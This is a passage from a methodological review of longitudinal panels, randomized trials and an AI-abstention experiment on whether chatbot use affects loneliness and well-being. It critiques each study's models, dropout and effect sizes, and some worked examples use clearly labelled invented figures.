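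### What carries over to chatbots

The internet studies suggest that an estimate can go out of date while the study is still running. Haidt and colleagues make a similar argument when they set aside data from before 2013 because social media had changed so much. Chatbots change faster than the internet or social media. In a panel with yearly waves, participants who report "using a chatbot" at every wave may have talked to a different model each time, with a different memory, voice and personality. Unless researchers record which product people used and when, they can't tell whether users have adapted or the product has changed.

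Widespread adoption ruined the randomized study by Kiesler and colleagues, and it can also ruin a trial of chatbots, because anyone in the control group can easily open a free one. Paying existing users to stop partly avoids this problem, but only if the researchers check that participants don't switch to another chatbot.

Effects on peers may be weaker for chatbots than for social media, because someone who quits a companion chatbot doesn't miss conversations among friends, as someone who quits Instagram does. A deactivation experiment may therefore come closer to measuring the full effect of a chatbot than it did for Facebook. But chatbots could still affect people who don't use them. If a teenager's best friend starts taking every problem to a chatbot, the teenager may feel less needed and become lonelier. A study that follows only users would miss this, and one that compares users with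 non-users would count the teenager's loneliness as part of the baseline, making chatbots look less harmful than they are.

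## Panel studies of chatbot users

Most evidence on chatbots and mental health still comes from one-time surveys, but several research groups have now followed users for months. Their results differ on whether chatbot use makes people lonelier, and much of the difference comes from what the groups measured and when.

### Signs of influence in both directions

Of the panels, the twelve-month study that Hedrih describes comes closest to testing both selection and an effect. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, questioned 2,149 adults up to four times, four months apart. Half of the participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Their average age was 40.

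At each wave, participants reported how often they had used chatbots in the past four months for social purposes, including regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% reported such use at each wave, and the average frequency didn't change significantly during the year.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results. One measure was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others over the past four months. Despite the word "isolated", this question is about a feeling, so it measures loneliness rather than a lack of contact. The other was a broader, more stable measure of people's social connection.

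| | From loneliness to later chatbot use | From chatbot use to later loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later | People who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later |
| Social connection (broader measure) | People who felt less connected used chatbots more four months later | No significant link |

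The abstract gives no coefficients and doesn't name the statistical model. Hedrih's article and the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, which includes an interview with Dunn, also omit both. The latter reports that even small increases in chatbot use made a difference to loneliness, but gives no figure for how much loneliness changed with a given increase in use.

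The missing coefficients matter because even small links can be statistically significant in a sample this large. If 979 people answered two consecutive waves, a standardized path of about 0.06 would typically be significant in a CLPM. That is below a medium effect by Orth and colleagues' benchmarks, and it could be too small for any user to notice.

The choice of model matters even more. Folk and Dunn write in the abstract, "Increased social chatbot use predicted increased loneliness". That wording naturally fits a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model (RI-CLPM), which links departures from a person's usual levels. But psychologists often describe results from a standard cross-lagged panel model (CLPM) in the same words, because that model controls for earlier loneliness. If Folk and Dunn used a CLPM, stable differences between people could explain much of what they found.

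### Why the two loneliness measures disagree

Dunn's explanation in the interview is that people's feelings of emotional isolation can change over a few months, while their sense of how connected they are is part of a more stable self-image. Chatbot use would therefore affect their feelings first and might never change the self-image.

This is plausible, but a CLPM could produce the same pattern even if chatbot use and loneliness never affected each other. Suppose both depend on stable traits that correlate at 0.3, and everything else is noise. Suppose also that the stable traits account for half of the variation in chatbot use, half in answers to the single loneliness question, and 90% in the broader measure. With 979 people and two waves, a CLPM would typically give these results.

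| | Single question | Broader measure |
|---|---|---|
| Path from loneliness to later use | 0.08 (significant) | 0.10 (significant) |
| Path from use to later loneliness | 0.08 (significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

These invented results match the published pattern in all four cells. A single wave of the broader measure captures a person's usual level of loneliness almost perfectly, so once the model controls for it, chatbot use adds little to the prediction of that person's later loneliness. The broader measure is also better at predicting later chatbot use, because use depends partly on a trait related to usual loneliness.

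An RI-CLPM would avoid this problem, since all four of its paths would be zero on average. Confounders that last several months could still bias its estimates. A long spell of low mood, for example, could raise both chatbot use and feelings of isolation at two neighbouring waves while hardly changing how people rate their social connection. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves and other major events, but low mood often develops without one.

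The contrast between the two measures may also be weaker than it looks. One significant result and one non-significant result don't show that chatbot use affects isolation more than connection. Researchers would need to test the difference between the two effects to show that. For example, if the standardized paths were 0.06 and 0.04, each with a standard error of 0.025, only the larger path would be significant, although the two would be practically the same.

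The evidence for selection in this study is therefore firmer than the evidence for harm. Loneliness predicted later chatbot use with both measures, while chatbot use predicted later loneliness only with the single question. But as the invented example shows, a CLPM can also produce false evidence for selection, so this conclusion still depends partly on the model.

### What "four months later" means

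Each survey covered the previous four months, so the periods follow one another without a gap. For example, a survey at the end of April would cover January to April, and the next, at the end of August, would cover May to August. A conversation on 30 April and a lonely evening on 1 May would then count as chatbot use followed by loneliness one wave later, although they were a day apart. So would a conversation in early January and a lonely evening in late August, which were nearly eight months apart.

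A link from one wave to the next doesn't show that loneliness takes four months to develop. Anything that happens within a four-month period counts as part of the same wave, including any comfort people feel just after a conversation. Dunn says in the interview that people often feel more connected right after talking to a chatbot, but argues that this effect is easy to test and reveals little about the long term. Both findings could be correct, because they concern different timescales.

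### How much weight an exploratory result can bear

Folk and Dunn urge caution in drawing strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory. In an exploratory analysis, researchers can choose some of their measures, models and control variables after seeing the data, instead of choosing them all beforehand as they would in a confirmatory one. This flexibility makes it easier to find a significant result that wouldn't appear in another sample.

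Chance alone is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. If none of the four paths existed and the tests were independent, at least three would be significant in only about one in 2,000 studies. The tests aren't independent, since they involve the same people and the same measure of chatbot use, but the probability would still be low. The greater risk is that other reasonable choices would have given different answers. The conclusion about harm already depends on which of the two loneliness measures is used.

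The researchers could address this by running every reasonable version of the analysis, as Orben and colleagues did for social media. A new panel study with a preregistered plan that names one main measure of loneliness would be better still.

Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Of the participants, 979 (46%) answered all four surveys and another 466 answered three. The remaining 704 answered one or two, and those who answered only once provide no information about change. If the 979 used chatbots about as often as the whole sample, about 250 to 290 of them were social users at any given wave. The evidence about what follows a change in use comes from the even smaller number who started, stopped or changed how often they talked to a chatbot.

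The Association for Psychological Science's coverage calls the study exploratory but also says that increased chatbot use "led to" increased emotional isolation. The abstract says more cautiously that use predicted increased loneliness and "may, over time, exacerbate" such feelings.

### Earlier use and present use

After surveying Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues proposed a two-wave study to test both directions. They later carried out such a study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and 439 of them again after an average of a year. According to its subtitle, sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction.

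The paper measures chatbot use in several ways. Interaction intensity combines time spent using chatbots with answers to questions about how much they are part of a person's daily life and how much the person would miss them. Companionship use is based on either people's stated purposes or their own descriptions of their relationship with the chatbots. Self-disclosure is people's willingness to share personal matters with a chatbot. The well-being measure again includes only one question about loneliness.

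Write U for chatbot use and W for well-being, with 1 for baseline and 2 for follow-up. The model consists of two equations:

U(2) = a·U(1) + …

W(2) = r·W(1) + b·U(2) + c·U(1) + …

The dots stand for age, gender, relationship status, how long people had used chatbots, and a correction for dropout. The coefficient a measures how much use persists, and r does the same for well-being. The coefficient c measures the direct path from earlier use to later well-being, and b links use at follow-up to well-being reported in the same survey.

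| Measure of use | Same-wave link (b) | Direct path from earlier use (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.08 (p = 0.025) | −0.03 (p = 0.51) |
| Companionship, stated purpose | −0.06 (p = 0.10) | −0.03 (p = 0.27) |
| Companionship, own words | −0.06 (p = 0.04) | −0.03 (p = 0.37) |
| Self-disclosure | −0.07 (p = 0.056) | −0.04 (p = 0.37) |

No direct path from earlier use is significant. The evidence for "sustained" companionship comes from multiplying a, the persistence of use, by b, the same-wave link between use and well-being. For intensity, this gives 0.42 × −0.08, or about −0.03 (p = 0.025). Nobody doubts that heavy users tend to remain heavy users, so the result depends almost entirely on whether b reflects an effect of use on well-being.

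That link could just as well result from selection. Suppose chatbot use has no effect on well-being, but people turn to chatbots when their lives get worse. If each standard deviation that well-being fell below the level predicted from the baseline score raised use at follow-up by 0.15 standard deviations, the equations would give a same-wave link of −0.08. The path through sustained use would be −0.03, exactly as published. The direct path would be about +0.03, well within the published confidence interval of −0.13 to 0.06.

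The total link between baseline use and later well-being, c + a·b, distinguishes selection from real harm. It would be zero if only selection were at work, but the published estimates for intensity imply about −0.06, roughly the cross-lagged path that an ordinary CLPM would report. This link is small, and with only two waves it can't be separated from stable differences between people. In a sensitivity analysis, Zhang and colleagues replaced use at follow-up with simulated blends of use at the two waves. The link stayed negative throughout but weakened as the blend moved towards baseline use.

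The model can't show whether low well-being leads to more chatbot use, because neither equation includes a path from baseline well-being to later use. The researchers had the data to test this by adding W(1) to the equation for U(2). The study therefore does only half of what the group originally proposed.

#### Who came back

Only 37% of the original participants took part in the follow-up, mainly because the researchers couldn't contact the nearly 60% who were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Of the roughly 480 people who remained, 439 answered, or about nine in ten.

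The people who returned had used chatbots less intensively at baseline than those who didn't, and had lower well-being. This makes some of the paper's averages easy to misread. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 on a seven-point scale at baseline and 4.41 at follow-up, but the baseline figure includes all 1,182 people, so the difference between the two doesn't measure how much the people who returned changed. The statistical correction for dropout relies partly on how many tasks people had previously completed on Prolific, which may itself be related to how much time they spend alone.

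By the follow-up, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers recorded their use as zero. This could have distorted the results, because intensity is an average of standardized answers, where zero normally means average use rather than none. An analysis that excluded these 108 people avoids the problem. In that analysis, the same-wave link for intensity was stronger (−0.12, p = 0.003), and the direct path from earlier use was even closer to zero (−0.02).

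#### Did chatbots take the place of people?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether chatbots lower well-being by replacing time with other people. At follow-up, more intensive users spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). In the abstract, they conclude that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links between chatbot use and well-being.

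The coefficients don't support the word "mainly". The path through time with people is −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.02, about 30% of the same-wave link of −0.08. The remaining 70% is no longer statistically significant (−0.06, p = 0.074), but narrowly missing significance doesn't mean the link has been explained. Time with people also accounts for about 30% of the links for companionship and self-disclosure.

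Even the 30% may not reflect displacement, because the researchers measured in-person contact only at follow-up. People who gave up time with friends for a chatbot would look the same in these data as people who had always spent little time with others. The group's earlier survey found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, so the lack of contact quite possibly came first. To test displacement, researchers would need to know how much time people spent with others at baseline and whether it fell more among those who used chatbots more.

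#### How use becomes social

The study is more convincing on how chatbot use develops. People who used chatbots more intensively at baseline reported more companionship use a year later, even with their earlier companionship use held constant (0.32). Among the 331 people still using chatbots at follow-up, the share who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 52% to 66%.

Some people apparently start using companion apps for entertainment or out of curiosity and find company later. This complicates the idea of selection, which researchers often picture as a lonely person downloading an app to have someone to talk to. A panel that classifies people by their original purpose would count those who came for entertainment or out of curiosity as non-social users. If they became lonelier after their use turned social, the study would attribute the change to the wrong kind of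 use.

### When changes don't go together

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. The 2025 study distinguished seven uses of ChatGPT, including conversation, seeking advice, translation and programming. It used a parallel process latent change model, which estimates how much each person changed on each variable and whether those changes were related.

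When people were compared at one time, those who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice more were lonelier and, through this loneliness, had lower well-being. Changes over six months showed no such pattern. The paper suggests that the effects may be short-term. A simpler explanation is that there was no effect, and that people who are generally lonelier also ask ChatGPT for more advice. Such stable differences would appear in the comparison between people but not in the changes over time.

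The study found no longitudinal link, but it could have missed a moderate effect if few people changed their use much in six months. A latent change model also has trouble establishing order, because two changes over the same six months can be related whichever came first.

Programming was the only kind of use linked to declining well-being over time. Loneliness played no part in the link. Programmers may have had stressful jobs, or the result may be due to chance. With seven independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is about 30%.

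### Opposite signs in the same sample

Perceived support from a chatbot predicted both less loneliness and more social anxiety among Chinese vocational students. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,500 students who used AI chat tools, and 1,200 answered all three waves, about eight weeks apart. The main predictor was how much support students felt they received, not how much they used chatbots, so two students who each chatted for half an hour a day could have very different scores.

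In Hu's cross-lagged panel model, perceived support at the first wave didn't significantly predict loneliness at the second (coefficient −0.04, p = 0.064), but support at the second wave predicted less loneliness at the third (−0.17). One standard deviation more support went with 0.9 points less loneliness on a scale from 8 to 32.

Perceived support also predicted more anxiety about social situations at the following wave, by 0.16 both times. Social anxiety predicted more loneliness. The path from support at the first wave, through anxiety at the second, to loneliness at the third was +0.04. The paper's interpretation is that chatbots may comfort students directly, but that students who get easy support from them may also become less comfortable with people.

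Stable differences between students could produce both the positive and the negative associations. Students who generally feel supported may rate both chatbots and people highly, and feel less lonely for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Socially anxious students may especially appreciate a listener that doesn't judge them. In a cross-lagged panel model (CLPM), both of these lasting differences can appear as effects over time.

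There are signs of such tendencies in the data. The original CLPM fitted poorly, and the fit improved when Hu added paths from each variable at the first wave to the same variable at the third, as expected if people tend to return to their usual levels. Hu also tried an RI-CLPM, which would have separated those levels from changes within each person, but the software found no stable solution.

One of the eight items on the loneliness scale is whether students consider themselves outgoing, which is close to a measure of social anxiety. The path from social anxiety to loneliness may therefore be partly a result of this overlap.

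#### Who seemed to benefit

The link between perceived chatbot support and lower loneliness appeared only among students with good support from family and friends. It was −0.29 for students whose support was one standard deviation above average and −0.02 for those one standard deviation below. This resembles the "rich get richer" pattern that Kraut and colleagues found for the early internet. It contrasts with Chen and colleagues' survey of older adults in Guangzhou, in which the difference in loneliness between chatbot users and non-users was largest among people with few contacts.

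Age or study design might explain the contrast. Hu compared users who felt more supported by chatbots with users who felt less supported, while Chen and colleagues compared users with non-users. Neither study shows who would benefit from starting to use a chatbot.

Some of Hu's figures are also hard to reconcile. Students' average depression scores were almost the same at the second and third waves (12.39 and 12.45), with a similar spread, yet the reported share scoring 10 or more rose from 55.0% to 72.9%. Support from family and friends at the first wave barely predicted loneliness eight weeks later (−0.05) but strongly predicted it sixteen weeks later (−0.45), even though the model controlled for loneliness in between. The opposite signs are better treated as a hypothesis until another sample gives similar results.

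### Distress before dependence

*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found evidence for selection only. The researchers surveyed 5,057 Chinese adolescents in spring 2022 and 3,843 of them again that autumn. In a cross-lagged panel model (CLPM), adolescents with more anxiety and depression later scored higher on AI dependence, meaning excessive use that is hard to control. Earlier dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. Adolescents in distress seemed to become more dependent partly because they used AI to escape their problems or for social contact, but not because they used it for entertainment or practical purposes.

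The study has limited relevance to chatbots today. Its definition of AI includes voice assistants and social robots, and both waves took place before most people had tried ChatGPT. Between the two waves, the share of adolescents the researchers classed as dependent rose from 17% to 24%, so many were still forming their habits. The outcomes were anxiety and depression, so the study can't show whether dependence made anyone lonelier.

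The one-way result also has the same weakness as Folk and Dunn's result for social connection. If anxiety and depression are more stable than dependence on a new technology, a CLPM will tend to find a path from distress to dependence and little evidence of the reverse, even when neither affects the other. But stable differences usually bias the estimate towards harm, so a CLPM that still finds no harm is somewhat reassuring if its confidence interval is narrow.

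In their review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) conclude that "across studies" psychological symptoms are more consistently linked to later AI use and dependence than AI use is to later symptoms. The only longitudinal evidence they cite for this is the study by Huang and colleagues. One panel from 2022 can't establish a consistent pattern, and they also note that longitudinal evidence on adolescents is especially limited.

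Another three-wave study, *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, unexpectedly found that students who were more dependent on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which was linked in turn to fewer anxiety symptoms. According to the paper, this shouldn't be read as evidence that dependence protects students, because the dependence scale includes worries about being replaced by AI and pressure to compete. High scores may partly identify students who are engaged in their work.

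"Dependence" means different things in the two studies, as "loneliness" does in the others. A disagreement between panels is hard to interpret when one measures how often people seek company from a chatbot, another measures how supported they feel by it, and a third measures how hard they find it to stop using it.

### The panels side by side

The table shows paths over time unless otherwise noted. For studies that measured well-being or distress instead of loneliness, it shows results for those outcomes.

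| Study | Waves and lag | Model | From loneliness or distress to later use | From use to later loneliness or distress | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | 4 waves, 4 months apart | Not named in the abstract | More use, with both loneliness measures | More emotional isolation; no significant change in social connection | Exploratory, and evidence of harm depends on a single question |
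| Zhang and colleagues | 2 waves, about 12 months apart | Path model with a same-wave link | Not tested | Direct path to well-being near zero (−0.03 for intensity); same-wave link −0.08 | Can't tell whether use or lower well-being came first |
| *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* | Followed for 6 months | Parallel process latent change model | No order established | No longitudinal link through loneliness | Related changes don't show which came first |
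| Hu | 3 waves, about 8 weeks apart | CLPM; the RI-CLPM found no stable solution | Not among the main results | Less loneliness directly (−0.04, not significant, then −0.17); more through social anxiety (+0.04) | Measures perceived support instead of use, and doesn't separate stable traits |
| Huang and colleagues | 2 waves, spring and autumn 2022 | CLPM | More AI dependence | No significant link to anxiety or depression | Didn't measure loneliness, and mostly predates ChatGPT |

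## Randomized trials and natural experiments with chatbots

Participants in the panel studies of chatbots chose how much to use them, whereas researchers running a randomized trial assign use at random. In some trials, researchers have given people a chatbot to talk to, and in one they took AI away from people who already used it.

### What a lottery can and cannot fix

Random assignment makes groups alike on average in every respect, including things nobody measured and things that haven't happened yet, such as losing a friend or starting a new job during the study. Any difference in loneliness at the end should therefore come from the assigned condition or from chance. Chance still matters in small trials. With 100 people per group and no adjustment for earlier loneliness, two groups treated exactly alike would differ in loneliness by more than 0.28 standard deviations in one trial out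 of twenty.

The result also depends on what the other group does. A chatbot may look helpful compared with sitting alone but not compared with texting a classmate. Participants usually know which group they are in, so people who expect a chatbot to comfort them may report feeling comforted. Some people ignore their instructions or leave the study. If more people leave one group than the other, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

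Random assignment guards against confounding only in comparisons between the assigned groups. A comparison of heavy and light users within a trial is observational, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

### An observational result inside a trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four.

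The second finding is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment. Average daily use ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28, but participants were not randomly assigned to these amounts. Someone whose best friend moved away in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT longer and also been lonelier at the end. The analysis controlled for loneliness at the start, but it still has the same weakness as a two-wave CLPM.

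Chosen use can also distort a randomized comparison, as the voice conditions show. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used the neutral and expressive voices were less lonely than people who used text, with coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03. However, this analysis held daily use constant, even though the conditions affected it. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. At six minutes a day, the analysis was therefore comparing unusually keen text users with about average voice users.

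Suppose the chatbot has no effect on loneliness, but people inclined to use it more are already lonelier, by 0.03 points for each extra minute of use. Holding minutes constant would then make the neutral voice appear to reduce loneliness by 0.04 points (0.03 × 1.2) and the expressive voice by 0.05 (0.03 × 1.8). These false benefits are about as large as the reported ones. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the groups as randomly assigned, without adjusting for anything that happened after assignment.

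The assigned voices can't serve as an instrument for the effect of extra minutes either. The expressive voice increased use, but it may also have comforted or annoyed people apart from the extra time. To learn what longer use does, researchers would have to assign usage time, for example by asking one group to chat for five minutes a day and another for thirty.

Loneliness fell slightly during the four weeks, and so did time with other people. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues point out.

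The trial was part of a larger project with OpenAI, whose researchers published a companion analysis of ChatGPT platform data. *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in conversations. Platform data can show how people use ChatGPT outside a study, but these people also chose how much to use it, so a link between heavy use and poor well-being could reflect selection.

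### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence that chatbots can reduce loneliness concerns the minutes right after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran several experiments in which people rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after a task. One compared five ways of spending fifteen minutes.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
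|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Chatting was clearly better than doing nothing, but this is a weak comparison. The people assigned to do nothing had to sit alone with their thoughts, without a phone or company, and became lonelier.

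The paper also concludes, on weaker evidence, that chatbots relieved loneliness more than YouTube and about as much as another person. The fall in loneliness was statistically significant after a chatbot conversation but not after YouTube. However, the difference between the two falls was 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.4, so it could easily be due to chance. The results for chatbots and humans were almost identical, but with so few participants, either could have been better by 6 points.

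Exclusions after random assignment also weakened the experiment. The table covers 227 of the 601 people recruited. Most of the others had failed a question about the order of the survey's questions, and the results were similar when the researchers included them. The disguised chatbot condition has a more serious problem, because the analysis kept only the 37% of people who believed they were talking to a person, and such trusting people may react differently to any conversation. People who had waited a minute without finding a human partner were also put in this condition, so assignment to it wasn't entirely random.

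A later experiment with 1,381 people had a better comparison, because everyone spent fifteen minutes with a chatbot built on the same language model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who talked to a caring companion and by 2.1 among those who used an unemotional assistant. It didn't fall among people whose chatbot could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Time spent with a chatbot therefore doesn't by itself explain the drop, but people may have guessed that the friendly chatbot was supposed to make them feel better.

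De Freitas and colleagues attribute most of the difference to "feeling heard", which participants rated at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. Random assignment shows that the companion made people feel more heard, but not that feeling heard reduced their loneliness, because people who felt less lonely after the conversation may also have given the chatbot more credit for listening.

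#### Does the relief last until the next day?

In a week-long experiment, one group talked for fifteen minutes a day to a companion chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, while a control group only rated their loneliness. In the chatbot group, loneliness averaged 36.6 before conversations and 30.7 after them, a fall of 0.20 standard deviations.

The chatbot users' ratings after a conversation were about 5 points lower than the control group's, so the control group must have averaged roughly 36. The chatbot users were therefore about as lonely as the control group just before they chatted. Chatting relieved loneliness each day, but there is little sign that the relief lasted until the next conversation. The gap between the control group's ratings and the chatbot users' ratings after a conversation also didn't grow significantly during the week.

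Loneliness declined in both groups over the seven days. The paper suggests that people may have found the daily questions themselves supportive. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with this decline.

More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because the chatbot group's daily task took twenty minutes instead of one or two. The main analysis included only people who completed all seven days. Analyses that included the dropouts or matched the groups on demographics gave similar results. However, matching on age and sex wouldn't correct the bias from dropouts if people left because the conversations had stopped helping them.

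### Weeks of assigned conversation

Trials found no clear reduction in loneliness among people who chatted every day for several weeks, so the comfort from each chat may not add up. However, some of the trials were too small to detect a modest benefit.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Word games are a good comparison because they also involve typing and looking at a screen every day. Participants submitted screenshots as proof and completed their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. At the end, the groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and community.

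The analysis included the 155 people who finished, about 78 in each group. A simple comparison of groups this size has a standard error of about 0.16 standard deviations, so the trial would have reliably detected only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. A chatbot could have made people noticeably more or less lonely without producing a significant result.

The groups differed in one way during the trial. After one and two weeks, people who talked to Replika said more often that they wanted company or someone to talk to. They averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale after a week, compared with 1.46 among those who played word games. The difference was gone by day 21. Talking to Replika may have made people notice that they missed company, or made them want more conversation in general. The trial tested several outcomes on several days, so the result needs confirmation.

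People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had helped their social lives more, but the separate measure of social health showed no such link. Again, the study did not assign people to see Replika that way. People who think highly of a chatbot may overstate how much it has helped them.

#### A chatbot or a fellow student

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-semester university students. Every day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive AI "friend" and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the group that texted another student became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the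 journal did.

This result may be compatible with the experiment in which fifteen minutes with a chatbot helped about as much as fifteen minutes with a person. That experiment measured loneliness immediately after the conversation, while Li's group looked for change over two weeks. A chatbot could help as much as a stranger in one conversation but less than a fellow student as the two students get to know each other.

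The human partners also offered more than text messages. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the student pairs had met briefly face to face before texting, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. A fellow student might also introduce someone to a wider circle of friends. These advantages may be why human contact helps more, but they make it hard to tell whether the students benefited from better conversations or from the prospect of a friend on campus.

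The trial had about 100 students per group, so it could also have missed a modest benefit of the chatbot over the journal. The students had just started university, where most were surrounded by potential friends. A housebound widower may have no one to text, so his practical alternative to a chatbot may be closer to the journal.

#### Warm and cold versions of the same chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial of whether a chatbot's friendliness matters. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same language model. They altered the model's internal calculations to make its replies more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in the user, while the least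 was cold and formal. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

Relationship-seeking versions improved social health by 0.04 standard deviations compared with relationship-avoiding ones (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). This narrow interval makes the result more informative than a non-significant result from a small trial. Over four weeks of short conversations, the relationship-seeking versions were probably at most 0.10 standard deviations better and at most 0.02 worse. However, the measure combined loneliness with contact with friends and family, so if the relationship-seeking versions reduced both, the two changes could have cancelled out.

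People felt better immediately after talking to the warmer versions, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank over the month. At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points.

Attachment grew even as the novelty wore off. People assigned to warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and more interest in seeking AI companionship in future, both by about 6 points out of 100. Because the chatbots were assigned, selection can't explain these effects. They also suggest that loneliness isn't the only thing that draws people to chatbots, because a chatbot's design can make people want more of it without making them any less lonely.

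All the participants talked to an AI for the full month, so comparing the warm and cold versions can't show whether AI conversation is better than none. Kirk and colleagues also report that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. They based this claim partly on a comparison with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation. They recruited both groups from the same pool but didn't randomly assign people between them, so this comparison is less secure than the one between versions.

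After a month, people assigned to discuss emotional and personal matters had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people assigned to discuss British politics. In a non-randomized comparison with the single-conversation group, emotional conversations made no difference and political ones seemed to help. If that comparison is right, the gap between the two topics may reflect a benefit from political conversations rather than harm from emotional ones.

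### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues instead paid existing users to stop. They recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. They randomly assigned 306 to avoid all AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

The control participants also went without AI, but for only one day. Giving them a similar task was meant to make them less likely to drop out or guess what the researchers hoped to find. The trial therefore measures the effect of thirteen extra days without AI.

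The table shows the difference in change between the groups, in standard deviations. A negative number for loneliness means that loneliness fell more, or rose less, in the fourteen-day group than in the control group.

| Outcome | Effect of abstaining for two weeks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
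| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Social interactions per day (daily questionnaires) | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socializing per day (daily questionnaires) | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working per day (daily questionnaires) | −0.05 | 0.58 |

Abstaining had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader well-being, and its effect on loneliness was small. On the 3-to-9 loneliness scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the effect would be about 0.15 points, or 0.1 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to −0.01 standard deviations, so the true effect could be almost twice as large or close to zero.

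#### Why might quitting a practical tool make people less lonely?

Most participants (84%) said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. About a fifth of participants had never used AI socially.

Zhao's group suggests that AI replaces small exchanges with other people. Someone who would once have asked their mother for a recipe or a colleague for ideas can ask ChatGPT instead. In the abstainers' written responses at the end, 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions as an explanation. Overall, 41.5% of responses described better social interactions, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed interactions.

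Exploratory analyses fit this explanation. People who abstained spent more time socializing and were more satisfied with their social lives after a week, and both were associated with less loneliness at the end. Because a lottery decided who abstained, the results are evidence that abstaining increased socializing and satisfaction. The lottery didn't decide who socialized more, though, so the link with loneliness could also arise because people who were becoming less lonely for other reasons went out more.

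The trial can't show what would happen if lonely people gave up a companion chatbot. It removed practical and social use together, and the small amount of social use could have helped, harmed or made no difference. It also can't show that people with nobody else to ask would benefit if they stopped using ChatGPT for work.

#### Payment and expectations

People in the fourteen-day group received $80 if they complied, and people in the control group received $5.71. The money could have improved some people's mood or paid for an evening out. The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depended heavily on a chatbot for company might have refused, and might have reacted differently to giving it up.

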